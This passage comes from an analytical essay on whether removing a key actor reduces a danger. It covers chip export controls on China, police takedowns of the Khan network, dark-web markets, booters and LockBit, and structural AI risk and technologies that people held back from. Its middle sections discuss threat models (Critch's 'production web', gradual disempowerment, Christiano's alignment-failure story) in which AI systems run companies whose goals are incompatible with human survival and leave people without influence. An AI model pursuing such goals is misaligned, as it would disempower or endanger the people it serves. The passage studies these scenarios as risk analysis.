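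Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shows the effect most clearly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while the American market leader, Nvidia, will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their combined computing power will be less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. Huawei's main shortage at present is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before controls on them took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

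As China learns to make more memory, chip speed will account for more of its disadvantage. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, its advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from about threefold to ninefold, partly because Chinese factories without EUV machines cannot pack transistors as densely. A country that gets around one chokepoint may therefore still be held back by another.

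Satellite images give a rough check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 it had about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a figure of 1,112,000 for the world's largest, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 and 18% of its electrical capacity, so the gap comes both from having less electrical capacity and from using chips that do about 2.5 times less work per watt. A shortage of chips, rather than electricity, holds Chinese data centres back, according to Epoch AI's analysis as reported in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

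Two sites can't show how much the controls reduced China's computing power, because nobody knows what Huawei would have built without the controls. Horinger also relied partly on foreign parts. It mostly uses the Ascend 910C, and engineers who took one of these chips apart found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of such parts. With tighter enforcement, Horinger's 7% would probably have been lower still.

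### What they did not limit

Chinese companies can rent computers abroad that they could not import. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute puts China's computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of that through foreign cloud services. It expects the total to nearly double in 2027, with about 65% still coming from American-designed chips.

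The US government has both loosened and tightened the rules. Since January 2026 it has been willing to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200, which has about twice the arithmetic speed of Huawei's best chip. In November it tightened the rules on renting by requiring licences for large data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies, according to *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. These changes make it even harder to say what the controls have done, because the policy has differed from year to year.

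The controls have constrained Chinese AI models much less than Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Without the controls, the lag might have shrunk or disappeared. But a chokepoint in equipment limits capabilities less when developers can copy some of the results without that equipment.

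The effect of a chip shortage in China on the total risk from AI also depends on whether American developers use a larger lead to slow down.

### Running models on Huawei's chips

On 1 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published data from its own service comparing Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chip with an unnamed competitor. People in the industry generally take the competitor to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model typically began answering after 277 milliseconds on the Huawei chips and 205 on the competitor's. It then produced 138 tokens (pieces of words) per second on Huawei's and 239 on the competitor's. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Huawei chip earned 118 yuan an hour, 37% of the competitor's 318.

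The figures show that Huawei's chips can already carry heavy commercial traffic. Few users would mind the difference in speed, but DeepSeek needs almost three Huawei chips to earn as much as it does from one of the others. It did not publish what the chips cost to buy and run, so it is unclear which is the better investment.

The Huawei chip does better at answering users than its peak arithmetic speed would suggest, because writing an answer depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. It has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200 but 17% of its peak arithmetic speed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. It is about three times slower than the GB200 at reading long prompts, which depends more on arithmetic. Training a new model also takes a great deal of arithmetic, so good results in answering users are weak evidence that the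 chip can replace Nvidia's for training.

TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and to use them only to run models, not to train them. That is half of the roughly 320,000 chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can deliver.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. Epoch AI recounts that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that a group including Huawei has since used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro (refining the model after its main training). The main training run is still the hardest part to move off Nvidia chips.

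### Did the controls hasten a substitute?

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, regards outside pressure as a catalyst for Chinese self-reliance, according to *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that going too far with export controls could speed up China's own chipmaking. Both men have an interest in saying so, since ASML would lose sales under stricter controls and Huawei would like its rivals to think the controls have failed.

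Epoch AI thinks Huawei will stay far behind this decade, but it describes a way the controls could help Huawei. Developers who can't get Nvidia's chips switch to Huawei's and run into software faults. Huawei fixes the faults, and the better software attracts more developers. DeepSeek's release fits this pattern because it included both the code and the data, and other Chinese companies can now use it. But the same code runs on Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

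The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that loosening the controls would help China far more. If the United States sold it three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this. Three million H200s have roughly the arithmetic speed of three million H100s, and Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The controls also did not start China's effort to make its own chips, which Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* dates to years before the AI boom.

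These views are compatible, because the controls can leave China short of chips for years and also end its need for American ones sooner. The shortage is much better documented. The controls may plausibly have sped up the development of substitutes, especially in software and in chips for running models, but nobody has a good estimate of how much time they saved Huawei.

The controls might not be a mistake even if they greatly accelerate China's progress toward making its own chips. Suppose they make China self-sufficient in 2032 instead of 2036. The United States then loses four years in which it could have cut off the supply, but if it would have kept selling chips throughout, China would have had them in those years anyway. The loss is serious if the most dangerous AI systems arrive between 2032 and 2036, when the ability to cut off China's supply would have been most useful, or if Chinese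 factories by then make more chips than China would have bought. If those systems arrive before 2032, the controls will have limited China's computing power when it mattered most.

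## What happened when authorities closed down a central supplier?

The key-player model assumes that nobody replaces a removed member. When police close an illegal supplier, an important member of a network disappears on a known date, so researchers can see how far this assumption holds by watching what the other members do. The evidence is best for cybercrime, which leaves detailed records. There is much less evidence for nuclear technology, where the only well-documented case of comparable importance is the network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan.

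### How to measure the effect of a closure

Comparing the week before a closure with the week after can mislead, because activity also changes with the season and the long-term trend. Researchers therefore often use an *interrupted time series*, which estimates how much activity there would have been without the closure. For counts of cyberattacks, a typical model is

log(expected attacks per week) = trend + season + *β* × closure

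The closure variable is 1 during the weeks when the closure seems to have an effect and 0 otherwise. If its coefficient is *β*, attacks in those weeks are *e*^*β* times what they would have been without the closure. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, estimates *β* at −0.393 for one police operation. Since *e*^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were 32% lower than expected.

Researchers can also count how many of a closed supplier's customers move to another supplier, a shift criminologists call *displacement*. A third measure is how long total activity takes to recover. These measures can give very different results for the same closure, since a website may close permanently while its customers lose only a few days of trade.

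### The Khan network

Khan ran Pakistan's programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges, using designs he had copied while working in the Netherlands. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign suppliers sold the technology abroad. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president. Libya, the most ambitious customer, ordered 10,000 centrifuges and also received a bomb design.

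In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship bound for Libya to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear-weapons programme, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. By March the United States had removed the programme's remaining equipment.

Libya's programme ended, but Iran's and North Korea's continued. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006 and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2015, mostly of a type based on Khan's designs. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 using plutonium, which it had produced without Khan's centrifuges. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

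The difference is consistent with how much each country had already learned. Libya was buying a nearly complete programme and, according to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was still at a very early stage. Iran could already make centrifuges itself. Closing the network also could not take back the knowledge it had spread. Investigators found bomb designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers in the network, and nobody can be sure how many other copies exist.

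Libya might have given up its programme even if it had not lost its supplier. It had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States seven months before the ship was seized, and it wanted relief from sanctions. The seizure probably did make it harder to keep part of the programme hidden.

### Dark-web markets

Dark-web markets are hidden websites where vendors sell drugs, stolen card details and other illegal goods, mostly for Bitcoin. Bitcoin payments are public, so researchers can trace users from one market to the next. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) traced users after 24 sudden closures, using 133 million transactions. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, and within about three days in half the cases.

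Five days after a closure, 85% of the expected regular users were trading on another market. The median user who moved had traded about $3,900, ten times as much as the median user who did not, so the closures mostly drove away small customers. About two thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the largest.

In July 2017 the police tried to exploit users' habit of moving to another darknet market when one closed. The FBI shut AlphaBay, then the largest market, without announcing it. Many of its users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that Dutch police had secretly taken over. The Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days, reading users' private messages, before they closed it and revealed the operation.

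van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream*, examined the 220 vendors who joined a third market, Dream Market, that July and August. About half had previously sold on AlphaBay alone, judging by the paper's chart and totals (its text says 40%). Only 2% had come from Hansa alone, and 40% had no traceable history. The number of vendors without a history rose just after the Hansa announcement, while arrivals from Hansa stopped. Some of them were probably old vendors who had abandoned their names, and with them the reputations that brought in customers. But others may have been real newcomers, and Hansa was small, so few arrivals from it would be unsurprising in any case.

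*Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web* (Chua, 2021) provides better evidence that the deception mattered. It measures trust by how much vendors on Dream Market gained from a good reputation. Trust fell significantly after the police ran Hansa, but not after the ordinary closure of AlphaBay.

The operation also left the markets less connected. Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces*, found that the number of vendors selling on several markets at once fell by 97% and was still low when their data ended in early 2021. Part of the initial fall was automatic, because a vendor who sold on AlphaBay and one other market had only one left, so the lack of recovery is better evidence of the operation's effect than the fall itself. But buyers soon returned in their previous numbers, and more of them than before used several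 markets.

Vendors have since found ways to keep their reputations when a market closes. When police closed the Archetyp market in June 2025, vendors reappeared within hours, according to the Global Initiative, which studies organised crime. They used digitally signed messages to prove that their new accounts belonged to the same sellers.

### Attack-for-hire websites

*Booters* are websites that let people with little technical skill pay to flood someone's internet connection until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are teenagers attacking opponents in online games. Collier and colleagues measured the effect of police action using decoy computers that record attacks around the world. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later rounds of closures using similar data, records from a network-security company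 and the booters' own published totals.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | None detectable | – |

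The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters. The third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market, and attacks began to grow again the following March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which used traffic data from internet providers and an exchange where networks connect, also found only a temporary reduction.

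In the December 2022 operation, police seized 48 booters, half of all those working. Of these, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had. The number of attacks recovered anyway, apparently because new, small booters opened. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, including nine they had also seized in December, and all 11 returned. The operators who were easiest to deter had presumably left already, and the others had become quicker at setting up new sites.

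Even a short interruption can prevent harm, because each attack does its own damage. One set of decoys was recording about 45,000 attacks a week before December 2022. The model's estimate for those decoys, a 39% fall, would mean roughly 100,000 fewer recorded attacks over six weeks. But attacks then rose above their earlier level, and if some of these had only been postponed, the interruption prevented fewer attacks than the estimate suggests.

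### LockBit

*Ransomware* locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment. The LockBit group supplied ransomware to nearly 200 affiliates, who carried out the attacks. In 2023, LockBit accounted for 25% of the victims that ransomware groups named on their websites, and its nearest rival for 12%, according to Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on*.

In February 2024, police from Britain, the United States and other countries seized the servers, website and source code of the ransomware group LockBit. They also tried to make its affiliates distrust it. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes how police exposed affiliates on the group's own website and showed that LockBit had broken its promises to keep affiliates anonymous and delete stolen data.

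LockBit had a new website within days of the police operation. By 16 May it had claimed 154 victims, compared with 268 in the same period of 2023, according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*. At least 48 of the 154 were repeats of older attacks, and excluding them makes the fall at least 60% rather than 43%. The group may have been trying to look stronger than it was. QuoIntelligence's *Analyzing the Shift in Ransomware Dynamics* (2024) counted 174 claimed victims in May alone and interpreted them as retaliation for the operation. Revenue is harder to fake than victim counts, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%.

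The damage to LockBit did not produce a matching fall in ransomware. Its nearest rival, BlackCat, shut down in March 2024 after police had disrupted it. SC Media reported that, despite the disruption to both groups, the number of named victims stayed about the same, spread over 30% more groups. Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware* cites figures from the security company NCC Group showing that attacks rose by 50% in 2025, to 7,874. LockBit's main version fell out of the top ten that year.

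LockBit has since made a partial comeback. It posted more than 110 claims in December 2025, but LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026) found that only 48 were new. ITWeb's *Q1 2026 ransomware report* (2026) attributes 163 of the 2,122 victims claimed worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 to the group, or about 8%. It named 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June, but only four to ten a week from early August to early September, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026).

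Two years after the operation, LockBit's share of named victims had fallen to about a third of its former level, but the total number had grown. That growth doesn't prove that the operation failed to reduce ransomware, because the total might have grown even faster with LockBit at full strength. Counts of named victims are also a poor measure of harm. Groups mostly name victims who have not paid, so the count can rise because more victims refuse to pay.

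### What made an effect last?

Losing a supplier had the most lasting effect on customers who could neither do the work themselves nor buy it elsewhere. Libya could not easily have found another seller offering so complete a nuclear programme, while a booter's customers had dozens of alternatives. In this respect, a chokepoint such as ASML is more like the Khan network than a booter. But Iran's experience suggests that cutting off a customer has much less effect once that customer can make the equipment itself.

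Seizing websites and servers achieved little by itself when operators could replace them in hours or days. Closing several booters at once probably helped, since the 2018 operation had a longer effect than the closure of Webstresser alone. Which booters survived seems to have mattered more than how many were closed. The 2018 operation removed two of the three largest. The 2022 operation was much bigger, but the two booters responsible for over half of self-reported attacks survived it.

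Damaging trust looks more promising, but the cases don't isolate its effect. In the LockBit case, police exposed the affiliates and seized the servers in the same operation, and later named the group's alleged leader. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) tested distrust more directly in an online experiment with 392 people. Each market had three sellers, who could lie about their goods, and four buyers, who rated them. In some markets, the experimenters secretly kept a fifth of purchases from arriving.

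These failed deliveries cut the total gains from trade by 70%. Some of that was the value of the lost goods, but buyers also became more reluctant, and sales fell by 18%. Replacing a fifth of the ratings with random ones had no effect, perhaps because buyers relied on their own experience with a seller. The failed deliveries also raised the largest seller's market share from 41% to 59%, since a seller with two sales in a round rarely lost both. An operation that spreads distrust could therefore shrink a market and leave its leading supplier more dominant.

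Ransomware affiliates also tend to move to the leading groups that remain. When police shut down the ransomware group Hive in 2023, reported attacks dipped for about a month, and then its affiliates moved to LockBit and BlackCat, according to the security company Duo. Police later disrupted both groups.

### Why police targets are a biased sample

Police target prominent suppliers, often when those suppliers are busiest, and activity at a peak tends to fall anyway. Suppose weekly attacks vary between 80 and 120 around an average of 100, and police act whenever the number reaches 120. Attacks will usually fall by about a sixth afterwards, even if the police action has no effect.

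The time of year causes a similar problem. Police often act against booters just before Christmas, but Vu and colleagues also found a significant fall in two of their four datasets at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. They therefore treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips in attacks first and then matched them to events, which created another risk, that of false matches. The largest dip, 40% for eight weeks, began around the time a court sentenced a hacker to home confinement and community service, which seems a weak explanation for so large a fall. The dip lasted until the FBI acted in December 2018, so the FBI's operation may have received credit for a decline that had already begun.

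The way police choose targets can also make closures look less effective than they are. Police tend to act against markets that are growing, and growth can hide the effect of a closure. They also start with the suppliers they can reach most easily. In December 2022, 88% of the seized booter domains were registered in the United States, compared with 69% in May 2023. Later operations therefore face targets that are harder to close, so their results are weak evidence of what a first operation would achieve.

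Closures that police did not choose offer a partial check. Half of the 24 dark-web closures were *exit scams*, in which the owners stole their users' money, and trade recovered quickly after those too. But the owners also chose when to close, presumably when they were holding the most money.

A comparison between Britain and the United States is more convincing. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought search advertisements aimed at people in Britain who looked for booters, services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The advertisements warned that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and closed no supplier, but its effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

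## Would the danger arise whoever took part?

When police shut down dark-web markets and websites selling denial-of-service attacks, the trade usually recovered under different sellers. Some researchers think the most serious dangers from AI could arise similarly, through a process that tends to produce the same result no matter who carries out its steps. If that is true of a particular danger, removing one company would change who takes part but do little to reduce the danger.

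### Agent-agnostic processes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) uses the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It is *agent-agnostic* because whoever is in front picks the route and the rest follow, and the leaders may change along the way. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member.

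His main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin trading mostly with each other, until they no longer need any company run by people. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show harm in court. By the time people realise the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Industry eventually uses up or destroys something people need, such as farmland or drinking water.

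Critch then retells the story with different actors and a different order of events.

| Version | What is different |
|---|---|
| 1a | Managers' jobs go first, and the companies abandon human-run banks because they are too slow |
| 1b | Engineers' jobs go first and managers' jobs later |
| 1c | Banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies |
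| 1d | Automated organisations trading in a new digital currency take over, mostly in little more than a year |

Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives all of them. Critch describes this competition as a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. If one company refuses to automate, its costs stay high, its customers leave for cheaper rivals, and the rivals expand to serve them. Total automated production returns to roughly its earlier path, and other companies learn that refusing loses customers. The same thing happens to countries in version 1c, where those with strict rules either relax them or lose economic importance.

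Critch would therefore try to weaken the competitive pressure as well as make each company's AI safe. He also thinks some of these processes are worth building, such as a market in which private regulators compete to control AI risks.

The four versions illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since Critch chose all the endings. A reviewer who admires the essay objects that almost every scenario assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. If the control loop is slow or weak, one actor's refusal has time to change the outcome.

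### Where the pressure comes from

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts paid too much attention to the last step before a disaster, when someone misuses a system or the system malfunctions. They called for attention to *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and surroundings that technology creates or that shape its use. They argued that in many situations, changing one participant's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to asking what set off an avalanche, when it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep.

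One of their examples fits the comparison poorly. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking, partly because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The cause was structural, but that chief executive could probably have removed much of the pressure alone, so a risk can have structural causes and still depend on one person. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that defining a category of risks by how important their structural causes are would leave its boundaries vague.

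Allan Dafoe's work on the history of technology offers an explanation of why the pressure is so hard to escape. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. Many historians reject this view because close study of any invention shows people arguing, choosing and changing their minds. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe said both sides can be right at different scales. A community can choose how to live for a while, but it needs resources and must survive its neighbours. If one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose ground. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that states adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion.

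Dafoe's best example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gunmaking under central control and let the country's firearms fall far behind Europe's. He overstates the decline when he says Japan lost the technology altogether, since its gunsmiths never entirely stopped work. But outside competition did end the arrangement. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with steamships and modern cannon to demand trade, and within about 15 years a revolution had begun to modernise the country.

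Japan's choice lasted more than 200 years, helped by the sea around it. *No True Scotland*, an essay on surprising technological differences between premodern societies, argues that more paths were viable than people tend to assume, though it considers the objection that we can learn little about modern technology from such cases. That objection has some force, because few countries are now as isolated as Tokugawa Japan.

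### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story does little to explain why people would fail to intervene while they still could. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both need people. Wages make up around 60% of American output, and consumer spending around 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people lose that leverage even if no AI system tries to seize power.

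Their closest precedent is the *rentier state*, which is funded by oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent. They expect anyone who resists the change to lose out to those who don't. A country that forgoes the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might keep that influence but become weaker than countries that gave it up.

A remedy in one area can also cause problems in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them. This makes the process harder to stop than Critch's control loop alone, because the institutions that might intervene are losing their reasons to do so.

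*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A lasting limit on all developers would make that assumption false. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is possible but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

### Does the danger also need misaligned AI?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on *alignment* (making AI systems do what their operators want), objected in the discussion of Critch's essay that competition alone cannot produce the ending. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would automate, trade and reinvest as fast as any other. But its shareholders would want to go on living, so it would spend part of its wealth on food and clean air, and would warn its board if the economy were heading for disaster. In Christiano's view, the companies in the story destroy humanity because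 their AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense. In his own *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he calls similar to Critch's in many ways, the failure lies in the individual machines.

Critch replied that a board might order its automated chief executive to act too fast for consultation, because rival boards were doing the same. The AI would be following instructions, and the failure would be that the boards couldn't agree to slow down. He also argued that alignment is a matter of degree and that tiny defects compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation is alarming only if the defects are independent and nobody corrects them.

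Part of the dispute is about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose careful and ruthless companies each start with half the economy, and wealth grows at 30% a year when its owners reinvest everything. If the careful companies spend a fraction *s* of their returns on human welfare, then after *t* years their wealth relative to the ruthless companies' is

*e*^(−0.3*st*)

After ten years, the careful companies still hold 49% of the economy if *s* is 1%, but only 29% if *s* is 30%, and in that case they are becoming irrelevant. Christiano thinks the necessary sacrifice is very small. Critch accepts this for the long run but thinks that ignoring human values could give a large advantage early in a fast transition, when that advantage might decide who survives.

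Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories in his newsletter, suggested that each becomes much less plausible if either failure is largely fixed, and Critch agreed. If so, the danger would require both failures. A single laboratory could then prevent the outcome by finding and publishing a cheap, reliable method of alignment, even though it could not prevent it by closing.

Kulveit and colleagues would dispute that solving alignment is enough. In Christiano's argument, shareholders are protected because the AI works for them. People with no shares and no work to withhold would depend on the goodwill of those who control the AI. Alignment therefore seems likely to prevent the extinction in Critch's story, but much less certain to prevent most people from losing their influence.

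### How to tell whether a process is indifferent to its participants

The most direct test is whether the harm returns to its previous course after a participant is removed for reasons unrelated to the process. Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, nearly pass this test because attacks soon recovered after most closures. Academic biology passes only partly, because the newcomers who entered a field after a leading scientist died took it in a different direction.

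A second test is to change the pressure while keeping the same participants. If competition drives the process, shielding companies from it should change their behaviour more than replacing their leaders would. It also helps to look for cases where similar pressure led to different results, because a few of these would weaken the claim that the danger arises whoever takes part more than many similar outcomes would strengthen it.

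Any such claim also needs a time scale. Dafoe suggests that if nobody had invested in AI safety, the methods that make today's assistants behave acceptably might have arrived perhaps two years later, once customers demanded them. A two-year delay is negligible over 50 years, but it could be decisive if dangerous systems arrived in that time. Dafoe believes that individuals matter a great deal at pivotal moments, which is partly why he left academia for Google DeepMind.

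Nobody has properly tested whether the danger from advanced AI depends on who takes part, since the training pauses of 2026 were too short to show this. Gan's race model suggests that individual companies make some difference, because in the model one company's strict restraint lowers the risk even while its rivals race.

### Technologies that people held back from

If competition always forced capable actors to develop dangerous technologies, many more countries would have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many others have the industry and expertise. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden abandoned its programme before building any. Weak incentives cannot fully explain this restraint, because the military incentive was often strong. American protection reduced that incentive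 for allies, and American pressure helped to stop the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in the 1970s.

Biological weapons give more support to the sceptics. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. By Dafoe's reasoning, this should have put pressure on the United States to resume. But the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological ones.

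### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on to descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a cheap and widely used gene-editing tool, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born the following year. Several American scientists knew something of his plans beforehand.

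Thousands of laboratories use CRISPR and fertility clinics routinely inject eggs, so many teams could have attempted what He did. Yet at the start of 2026 those three children were still the only publicly known cases.

Some of this restraint was voluntary. Research groups in several countries edited embryos for study but never tried to start a pregnancy, and in 2019 prominent scientists, including some of CRISPR's inventors, called for a moratorium. Governments imposed the rest. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he is not known to have gone ahead. In the United States, Congress bars the drug regulator from considering an application. The bioethicist Françoise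 Baylis and her colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited the practice and none explicitly permitted it.

Demand for embryo editing was also small, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and because editing can destroy large pieces of a chromosome. Both the demand and the safety may change. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The same year, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. If safe editing becomes possible and parents will pay for it, the coming years will be a much better test than the last eight of whether the restraint depended on weak demand.

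### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger in the journal *Science* and estimated that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. A few laboratories can make important parts. In 2022, Ting Zhu's group in China reported making a large mirror enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, but a living mirror cell would also need a mirror ribosome (the machinery that makes proteins) and many other parts.

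Some of the scientists best placed to create a mirror cell have held back. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and gave up that goal after studying the risk. She and the other signatories asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. But at the start of 2026 no treaty specifically prohibited mirror cells, and scientists still disagreed over whether to restrict earlier steps such as a mirror ribosome. The main restraints on research are professional agreement and the difficulty of the work.

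These scientists have given up little so far by holding back. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Scientists also warned of the danger before companies had invested heavily or governments had come to see the field as a contest. An agreement is easier to reach at that stage, and Adamala's decision probably had more influence than it would have had ten years later.

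### Weak incentives or choice?

Weak incentives explain much of both cases, but people's choices helped to keep those incentives weak. He Jiankui had hoped for scientific glory, but the next scientist with the same ambition had to expect disgrace and possibly prison. Rebrikov's case suggests that, without official opposition, incentives would have led to a second attempt. The history of nuclear weapons shows that states can resist much stronger temptation when a powerful state rewards restraint and punishes those that pursue the weapons.

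Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were, because military and commercial incentives both favour it, the same systems have peaceful and dangerous uses, and compliance is hard to verify. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. His reasons are sound, but the war is weak evidence for them, because armies already fighting each other have far less room for restraint than companies or governments at peace.

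How much restraint is enough also depends on how the harm arises. One scientist who edits embryos harms a few children, so an almost complete ban prevents almost all the harm, but a single mirror bacterium could be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 teams could have edited embryos over ten years and one did, a rate of 0.01% per team per year. If 100 teams could one day build mirror bacteria and did so at the same rate, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one team building them within 50 years. Restraint that counts as a success for germline editing would therefore be a poor safeguard against mirror life, or against any AI system that is catastrophic the first time someone builds it.

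## Is "someone else would do it anyway" a good excuse?

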